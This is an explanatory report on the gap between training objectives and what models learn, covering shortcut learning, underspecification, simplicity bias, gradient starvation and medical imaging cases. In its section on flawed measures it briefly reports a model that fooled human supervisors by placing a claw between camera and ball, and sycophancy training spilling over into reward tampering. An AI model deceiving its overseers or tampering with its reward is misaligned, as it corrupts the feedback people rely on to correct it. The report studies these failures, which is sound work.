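# The gap between a stated objective and what a trained model learns

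## What is the gap between an objective and what a model learns?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a quantity to increase or decrease, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the parameters until that quantity stops improving. The objective is this quantity together with the data used to compute it. The intended task is what the engineers want the system to do, whether or not the objective captures it.

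A training objective is easy to confuse with what a model learns from it. When a team says it is training a program to recognise cows, it is training the program to lower its average error on a particular set of labelled photographs. The program can lower that error a long way without learning much about cows. Similarly, software that reads chest X-rays, a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, or a chat assistant trained on its users' approval can improve its score by learning a rule that nobody intended.

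### How training improves an objective

Training usually begins with random parameters. The model produces an output for an example, a formula known as the loss function turns that output into a penalty, and an optimiser changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After enough of these small steps the average penalty is low. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as

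$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]$$

Here $h$ is the rule the model implements, $x$ is an example, $\ell(h,x)$ is the penalty for that rule on that example, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average.

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, called its label, and the penalty measures how far the model's output is from that label. In reinforcement learning, the model acts (it moves a piece, writes a program, replies to a question), a grader returns a score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is another model trained on human judgements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fit both kinds of learning into the same formula by defining the penalty as the negative of the expected reward. A language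 model is typically trained both ways, first to predict text and later with rewards for its answers. A reward only ranks the outputs the model happens to try, without specifying the right one as a label does. If an output scores well because of a flaw in the grader, training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like it.

A low penalty on the training data proves little by itself, because a model with enough parameters can store the answers. Engineers therefore set aside some examples at random, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the examples they set aside. This held-out test catches memorising, but it misses any mistake that works equally well on the training and test examples. A great many mistakes do, because both sets come from the same source.

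Learning theory has the same limit. Its guarantees extend from a sample only to new examples drawn from the same distribution and measured by the same loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a rule can minimise the expected loss, with no statistical or optimisation error, and still violate an important requirement. This can happen if the loss barely penalises the violation, or if the data rarely contain the situation in which it matters.

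### A cow detector that has learned grass

Suppose the team collects 1,000 photographs, half of them with a cow and half without. Cows usually live in grassy places, so 475 of the 500 cows are standing on grass, while only 25 of the other 500 pictures show any grass. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" whenever there is grass gets 950 pictures right. A rule based on the animal's shape might do no better, since some cows are far away or half hidden by a hedge. The grass rule will also score about 95 per cent on held-out photographs from the same collection, but a detector that has learned it will miss a cow on a beach.

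Grass is a proxy here because it appears with cows in the training pictures and the model relies on it instead of on the cows. The proxy is hidden because the objective doesn't mention grass and a score of 95 per cent doesn't show which rule the model used. The statistical link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which uses the example of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits such a correlation, so it scores well on the usual test but fails when the correlation breaks. The move from meadows to beaches is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

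The story has a basis in fact. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed an image-recognition system that labelled a cow on a pasture with 0.99 confidence but missed a cow on a beach. They then measured the effect on wild animals, using pictures from twenty camera traps (fixed cameras that fire automatically). Each camera's background hardly changes, so a model can use it to help identify the animal. The error rate was 19 per cent at camera sites that had supplied training pictures and 41 per cent at new ones. This comparison does not isolate the background, since a new site also brings new distances, angles and light, but it does show how much a test at familiar sites can overstate a model's accuracy elsewhere. The same caution applies to current work. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a detector for British mammals with strong scores over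 31 classes, but acknowledges that its test does not show that the detector would work at a new site, with a new camera model or in a new season.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the answer to an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Such a correlation need not be accidental. The paper illustrates this with a model that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so the background is correlated with the answer in the real world. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the signature would also be correlated with the answer, but only because of how the pictures were collected. A model can use either as a shortcut. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends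 on the task, since someone who wanted to sort the birds by habitat would want the model to use the background. We therefore can't tell which correlations are spurious from the dataset alone, without knowing what the model is for.

Engineers usually shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, which also discards evidence that might help separate stable patterns from spurious ones. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a collection of handwritten digits that came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular version of this collection, mixes the writers evenly between the two sets, so it loses the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

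### The name "shortcut learning"

Researchers knew of such failures long before they had a common name for them. Some called them dataset bias, others covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these failures under the name shortcut learning and argued that they were symptoms of one underlying problem.

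Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two categories, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the location. A person would go by shape. A small standard network learned to use location. It passed the held-out test, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between location and category. Held-out pictures from the original source could not have shown which rule the network had learned, because all three rules work on them. Researchers use the term underspecification when many rules reach the same held-out score but behave differently in use. They call the tendency of training to settle on easily learned rules simplicity bias.

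Geirhos and colleagues took much of their framing from the study of animals and students. In one anecdote, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which rats see poorly. In the student example, Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorised the chapter the night before. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had and offers three numbers. Bob does very well, and judging by grades alone, he would seem to be the better historian. Educational researchers call his method surface learning, and they have found that it helps on typical multiple-choice exams but tends to fail on essay questions.

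The comparison works well for the exam, but it implies slightly too much understanding on the network's part. Bob presumably knows that the course was meant to teach him history and chose to cram anyway, whereas nothing in the star-and-moon network's training could have taught it that shape was the point.

### Three places where the gap opens

Every label in the cow example was correct, so the objective was not at fault. In other cases the objective itself is often flawed, and sometimes the problem is in behaviour that the objective never covered. This report calls these three kinds of gap ambiguous data, flawed measure and spillover, respectively.

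A flawed measure gives high scores to outputs that the designers do not want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a model for grabbing a ball with a claw. The model learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it were grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) discusses predictive policing, where the stakes are higher. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train models on past arrests. Arrests reflect where the police have been at least as much as where crime occurs. A model trained on them sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, the officers make more arrests there,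 and the next round of training data appears to confirm the prediction.

Designers settle for such measures because what they want is hard to measure or specify. Human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes, and properties like truthfulness are hard to define simply. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated, so nobody could write them out in full. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that the measure and the intended task do coincide when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker does the grading. In driving, a more typical case, a model trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people steer on a wide, empty road, while getting worse at handling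 rare hazards that hardly affect the average.

The general lesson about measures is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

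Goodhart's law fits the cow detector less neatly, because nobody made grass a target. The detector's problem is ambiguous data, meaning that each score is right but the training examples do not separate the intended rule from a proxy. One could also call this a flawed objective, on the grounds that an objective includes its data, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do treat the choice of pictures as part of the proxy. The distinction is still useful because it affects how to repair the detector. Its labels contain no errors to correct, so it needs pictures of cows away from grass and of grass without cows. The same ambiguity can arise in agents trained by reward, where competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations is called goal misgeneralisation.

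The third kind of gap is spillover, in which a change that improves the score on one task also alters behaviour that no score covered. This can happen because the same parameters produce everything a model does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a case in which training that encouraged sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also led to reward tampering (interfering with the process that computes the reward). Neither a wrong label nor a missing photograph quite describes this failure. The evidence for spillover is more recent than for the other two kinds.

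A real system can fall under more than one heading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then generalise badly from that imperfect version. Making a model more capable does not necessarily narrow the gap. Ngo and colleagues distinguish a model that acts incompetently in a new situation from one that competently advances the wrong goal. Better predictions about the world help with incompetence, but they can also make a model more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

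### Why the objective does not reveal the proxy

It might seem that a careful enough reading of the objective would show which proxies a model is going to rely on. The formula above rules this out. The penalty depends on the rule $h$ only through the outputs that $h$ produces. Take two rules, $f$ and $g$, where $f$ goes by the animal and $g$ by the grass, and suppose that they give the same answer on every picture that the source $\mathcal{D}$ can supply. Then the penalties agree picture by picture, and so do the averages:

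$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(f,x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(g,x)]$$

This holds no matter how many pictures the team collects from the same source. The objective scores outputs and contains no term for the reasons behind them. LaCroix likewise says that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it stands for.

Designers who already know that a model relies on grass can try adding a term that penalises its use. But that penalty would not stop the model from relying on a photographer's signature in the corner, or on some regularity in the pixels that no person would notice. To forbid every wrong reason, the designers would have to know every proxy in advance. Writing down the permitted reasons is no easier. Geirhos and colleagues remark that for complex problems, people mostly cannot formalise the intended solution, which is why they turned to learning from examples.

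## Why does the objective not settle which rule a model learns?

If the grass rule and the animal rule agree on every picture, they receive the same penalty, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. Exact ties are unusual in practice, but near-ties are common and cause the same problem. If two detectors score 95.0 and 95.1 per cent on a held-out test, an engineer has little reason to trust one over the other.

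D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, defined the problem in terms of a set of such rules. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the rules that a given kind of model can implement, and let $R(f)$ be the expected penalty of rule $f$ on the training distribution, which is what a held-out test estimates. With a small margin $\varepsilon$, the near-best rules are

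$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This does no harm as long as they all behave alike in use. If they don't, the procedure may still return a good one, but the score doesn't ensure that it will.

### Two features that always agree

The smallest example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an answer $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. In all the training data both features equal the answer. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its output is

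$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = (w_1+w_2)\,y$$

Any pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ therefore fits the data perfectly, including $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose the second feature flips its sign once the model is in use, so $x_2=-y$. The output becomes $(w_1-w_2)\,y$. The first pair still always gives the right answer, the second always outputs zero, and the third is always wrong.

The random starting values determine which pair of weights training finds. The squared-error penalty depends only on the sum of the weights, so its slope is the same with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$. Each training step therefore adds the same amount to both, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. This difference determines the model's output in use, so that output still depends on the starting values even if training drives the error to zero.

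Outside machine learning, too, different models can fit the same data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated infections from the start of an outbreak. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$, but early infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. Two pairs of values fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting guess for $D$ determined which pair the fitting procedure returned. Epidemiologists address this by using other information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

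### Models that differ only in their random seed

To see whether real systems have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only something arbitrary. This was usually the random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting values and the order of the training examples. After checking that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, they gave each one a stress test, which changes one feature of the input or setting to see whether the model depends on it.

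| Task | Copies and what differed | Held-out score | Result of the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (ResNet-50, a standard image network) | 50; seed | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | On heavily pixelated pictures, 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same (BERT, a language model) | 100; seeds in two stages of training | Correlation with human scores of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 |
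| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100; seeds in two stages of training | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Predicting kidney injury from health records | 15; seed and type of network unit | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision–recall measure | Lower and more scattered scores after a change to the timing and selection of blood tests |
| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000; choice among near-duplicate genetic variants | Similar for British participants | Much wider scatter for "non-British" participants |

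The sentence-similarity result is perhaps the clearest. The researchers measured a model's gender association with a profession by testing whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". These associations matched employment statistics closely in some copies and only loosely in others, although all the copies did the main task about equally well. Accuracy and gender association had a rank correlation of only 0.21. So a model did not need the stereotype to score well, and how much of it a copy learned depended largely on the seed.

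The medical results are weaker. Ten copies of a model that screens retina photographs varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007), but only 287 pictures came from that camera. For a model that classifies skin conditions, most of the extra variation between skin types could have been sampling noise, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

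Held-out scores can sometimes help predict behaviour elsewhere. The researchers also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger image network, on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings. Copies that did better on the standard test tended to do better on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47. For the 1,000 genetic models, the correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135, so performance on one was almost no guide to performance on the other. The problem is probably larger than these experiments show, since the researchers mostly varied the seed and left unchanged many other choices that engineers make for convenience.

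### When the wrong rule really does score best

In these experiments, the intended rule may have been among the near-best rules, but nothing singled it out. In other cases, an unintended rule scores clearly better. Suppose a cow detector that uses the animal's shape is right in 90 per cent of pictures, wherever they come from. One that uses the background is right in 95 per cent of pictures in the collection, but in only 50 per cent where the detector will be used. Anyone who chooses by held-out score will pick the background rule, and a larger held-out test will make that choice more certain. In use, the detector will be 40 percentage points less accurate than if it had used shape.

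If the background and shape rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14 per cent of the pictures in the collection. The background is right on 9.5 per cent of all the pictures and the shape on the other 4.5 per cent. A model with access to both cues therefore does best on the training data by following the background whenever they disagree, which makes the shape irrelevant.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. Their real-world example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, which may have been based partly on things the photograph didn't show, so the best-scoring model had to use them.

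If the training score conflicts with the intended task, identical training runs should all show the same defect, whereas underspecification produces copies that differ from one another. Fixing a conflict can also lower the held-out score. In the example above, giving up the background takes it from 95 to 90 per cent, while a model that is merely underspecified can in principle drop the proxy without scoring any lower. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary case in which a version of the kidney model trained without any timestamps scored just as well on the held-out test.

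An engineer can't tell from a held-out score which of these situations applies. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, engineers cannot use accuracy on data from the original source to select a model for different conditions, although other researchers had suggested that they could. They trained a range of classifiers on tumour slides from one group of hospitals and tested them on slides from two other hospitals. Accuracy at the original hospitals was not correlated with accuracy at either of the new ones. As with the landbirds and waterbirds, the assumption needed depends on what the model is for. Shape should come first in labelling birds, for example, but colour may matter more for traffic signs.

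### Simplicity bias

Training runs that differ only in their random seed vary somewhat, but they also fail in similar ways, which suggests that the choice among near-best rules is not purely arbitrary. The 50 ResNet-50 copies averaged 75.9 per cent on the standard test and 25.9 per cent on ObjectNet, where their standard deviation was just 0.2 points. The seed explains that small spread but not the drop in accuracy. Some of the drop may come from harder pictures or from a structural conflict, but training also has consistent tendencies, the best-studied of which is simplicity bias.

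The two-feature model can show a basic version of it. Suppose the second feature is three times as large, so that $x_2=3y$. Its weight now moves three times as fast as the other. If both weights start at zero, training ends at $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.3$. These weights fit the training data perfectly, with 90 per cent of the output coming from the second feature. When that feature flips, the output is $0.1y-0.9y=-0.8y$, and the model is wrong every time. The model relies mostly on the second feature because that feature's weight grows faster, not because of a random seed.

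"Simple" is harder to define in neural networks. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which they could measure simplicity. A single cut separates the two classes on the simplest feature, while on the harder ones the classes lie in five or seven alternating bands, so a rule has to change its answer several times as the feature's value increases. Every feature predicted the answer perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the answer. The network's ability to separate the classes fell to chance when they shuffled the simplest feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the others together.

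The same pattern appeared with pictures that stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the network used the digit and ignored the vehicle. In the artificial data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than each of the harder features. Simplicity bias therefore also lowered the ordinary test score, rather than only deciding between equally accurate rules.

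Teney and colleagues later used a version with four pictures in each image, all of which matched the label during training. The standard network scored about 99 per cent when only the digit tile remained informative, and about 50 per cent, which is chance, when only one of the other tiles did. Networks could still learn from the other tiles, reaching 92 per cent on the house numbers, 81 per cent on the clothing and 69 per cent on the vehicles when trained on data in which only that tile was informative.

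These are extreme results from data that researchers built to produce them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that early demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. In an ordinary photograph, it isn't clear where one feature stops and the next begins. A network may also encode a feature it doesn't use, as Teney and colleagues found with the tumour slides. But simplicity bias can do damage even without an obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), it can harm one group relative to another even in balanced data, just because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

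### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Part of the explanation lies in the loss function. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Define the margin $m$ as the model's output multiplied by the correct answer, $+1$ or $-1$. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and a training step changes the weight on feature $j$ by an amount proportional to

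$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\;y\,x_j$$

The fraction at the front is the example's gradient weight, which every feature in the example shares. At the start of training, the margin $m$ is zero and the fraction is 0.5. If an easy feature then raises the margin to 5, the fraction falls to about 0.007, because the model already gets the example right and there is almost no error left to correct. A harder feature in the same example now receives about one seventy-fifth of its initial signal, even though it may be just as accurate and far more reliable elsewhere.

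This argument assumes that the easy feature is always right. In the collection of 1,000 cow pictures from the earlier example, grass gives the wrong answer 50 times, and that makes a large difference. A model that uses only grass will stop at a margin of about 2.9. At that point each of the 950 ordinary pictures has a gradient weight of 0.05 and each of the 50 exceptions has a weight of 0.95, so the two groups pull on the grass weight equally hard in opposite directions. If shape is right in all 1,000 pictures, its total signal has dropped from 500 to 95, roughly a fifth of its starting value, and half of what remains comes from the 50 exceptions. A few pictures of cows on beaches are worth much more than their number suggests. (A large enough network may also memorise the exceptions, which removes the signal without teaching it anything about shape.)

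The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues formalised it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In their demonstration, two classes of points curve around each other in a plane, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned to use the horizontal axis almost alone. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard methods for preventing overfitting all failed to restore the curve.

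They also proved a version of the result for two features whose learning is coupled. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained model's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2}<0$$

Making the strong feature stronger reduces what the model learns about the weak one. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks that behave almost linearly, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't establish how large the effect is in a modern system. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that this starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature still predicts the right answer when the model is used, ignoring the weaker ones protects the model from fitting noise.

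### The preferred rule changes with the amount of data

Gradient starvation might suggest that the easy feature always wins. A more recent account predicts when it will stop winning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected cost to minimise is

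$$L(p) + N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. The first term is paid once and the second is paid for every example. With little data the cheapest description uses a simple rule, even a rather poor one. As the data grow, accuracy comes to matter more than simplicity.

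Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. The shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, so the changeover point is 5,000 examples, after which the shape rule gives the shorter total description. To estimate $L(p)$ for a real network, Marty and colleagues added up the excess error the network makes while it is still learning the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

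They tested the account by training networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five. In one experiment, the digit always gave the right answer, and its colour matched the answer three times out of four. Networks with little training data relied on colour, while those with more data relied on the digit instead, so a larger dataset can remove the shortcut.

In another experiment, more data instead moved networks away from the intended rule. The researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so the digit could predict the label at most 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone was uninformative, because its meaning reversed between two halves of the data. But a pattern of pixels down the edge of each picture showed which half it came from, and a network that memorised 100 such patterns could combine them with the colour to recover the label exactly. With moderate amounts of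 data, simplicity bias kept networks from learning this complicated proxy, and they relied on the digit. With more data, they switched to the edge patterns, which would be useless on pictures from a new source.

Across many variations of these experiments, the predicted and observed changeover points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks had only two hidden layers and the pictures were small. Estimating a description length means training many networks from scratch, which would take a great deal of compute for a large model. The account also assumes a network uses one feature or another, whereas real networks shift gradually and can use a mixture.

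### The choice of optimiser

Since these tendencies come from how training moves through the possible rules, changing the optimiser can change which rule a model learns from the same data. This matters more in practice as the use of Muon spreads, a fast optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. With ordinary gradient descent, a network tends to learn strong features before weaker ones. Muon adjusts its steps so that the network learns them all at about the same speed. That seems as if it should correct simplicity bias, and earlier papers claimed that it would help with spurious features.

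Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that whether stochastic gradient descent or the Muon optimizer better learns the intended rule depends on the data. They added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the answer, and then tested the trained networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature. Stochastic gradient descent learned the digit first and reached a better peak score than Muon, which learned the digit and the pixel at the same time. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent relied on the pixel and Muon did better.

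A second experiment shows another drawback of learning everything at once. The task was to turn four numbers into four fixed outputs, with seven ways of encoding the input and seven output channels. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and channel. A network trained with gradient descent learned the common structure and handled all 49. A network trained with a simplified form of Muon reached an equally low training error but failed on combinations outside the training set, apparently because it had memorised each training combination separately.

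Other evidence supports reducing simplicity bias. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for solutions whose error stays low when the parameters change slightly. They showed that, in a simplified language model, it learns features at more even speeds than gradient descent does. Sharpness-aware minimisation is too slow for most large models, so they imitated its effect by repeating the training examples that a small model learned late. For language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, this improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by up to 18 per cent in relative terms. However, they did not test for spurious features. Models may well learn useful skills from the late-learned examples in a mathematics collection, whereas the late-learned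 pattern in the edge-pixel experiment was the proxy.

### Do more data or larger models close the gap?

More data from the same source help if the intended rule predicts better than the proxy but takes longer to learn, as in the first coloured-digit experiment. If the two rules predict equally well, as in the model with two identical features, no number of further examples will separate them. If the proxy predicts better, as the background does in the 95-to-90 example, more data push the model towards it. An engineer who doesn't know what the proxy is will usually not know which case applies.

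Data from a different source can narrow the choice of rule much further. In the two-feature model, a single example in which the features disagree adds the condition $w_1-w_2=1$. Together with $w_1+w_2=1$, this leaves only one solution, $(1,0)$, which is the rule that still works after the flip. Real data are noisier, but Teney and colleagues found something similar with the tumour slides. They set aside 1 per cent of the slides from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000, and accuracy on that sample almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest. This works only when developers already know where the model will be used and can get labelled examples from there.

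Larger models have a mixed record. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT, a scaled-up relative of ResNet-50 trained on a much bigger image collection, did better than ResNet-50 on every test. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was 52 per cent, against 26 per cent for ResNet-50. Two copies of BiT gave different answers on 25 per cent of those pictures, compared with 51 per cent for two copies of ResNet-50. But accuracy still varied between copies of BiT. The spread was narrower than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures and wider on ObjectNet and on pictures with altered contrast. BiT had both more parameters and more training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which produced the improvement.

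In theory, adding parameters should tend to increase the number of rules that fit the training data equally well, because a model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit them all in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network exactly and showed that models trained from two random starting points have the same held-out error, but a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs can triple one model's error while hardly affecting the other's. Pretraining on varied data should have the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains much of what a complicated rule needs, so it can learn that rule from less data.

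Very little of this evidence comes from models as large as those now in use. The language model in the seed experiments had 340 million parameters, and repeating such experiments means training the same model many times. Techniques that work on small problems may also not work on larger ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) presents a method that overcame spurious correlations in simple settings without special assumptions about the task. In language modelling, however, several methods for making a group of models learn different features did not significantly improve on models that differed only at random.

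## What do medical prediction models learn in place of illness?

Medical data contain shortcuts that nobody put there, unlike the data in many experiments on simplicity bias, which researchers built to contain a shortcut. Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, doctors treat some people sooner than others, and a patient's records reflect what the health system did as well as how ill the patient was. In the best-documented cases, the proxy for illness came from the image, the treatment patients had received, or the choice of label.

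### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept a third collection, from Indiana, for testing only. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Some of that difference was probably real, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which doctors use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling software may also have widened the gap, because it counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

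The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new pictures from the same two places and 0.815 in Indiana. Oddly, it reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because, in the mixture, the two patients in a pair often come from different hospitals. About 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other pictures came from NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount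 Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It gets a pair right when the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital, so its AUC is

$$0.92\times0.80+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92\times0.20+0.08\times0.80)\approx0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart was right on 99.95 per cent of NIH pictures and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai pictures. One obvious clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but covering it would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

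To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new pictures from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
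| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates are equal across hospitals, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the original hospitals. Unequal rates raised the internal score but not the score in Indiana. They may also have made the network worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana collection contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on all the original data had a higher AUC in Indiana than either network trained on a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756). The evidence that the hospital cue inflated the internal score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that pooling data from different hospitals reduced performance elsewhere.

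### COVID-19 detectors and their image collections

The early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these detectors, told his computer science department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021) that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

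DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. They combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also built a second dataset that looked safer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain, although the positives came from more hospitals and a different period. The networks reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing earns 0.5, they lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

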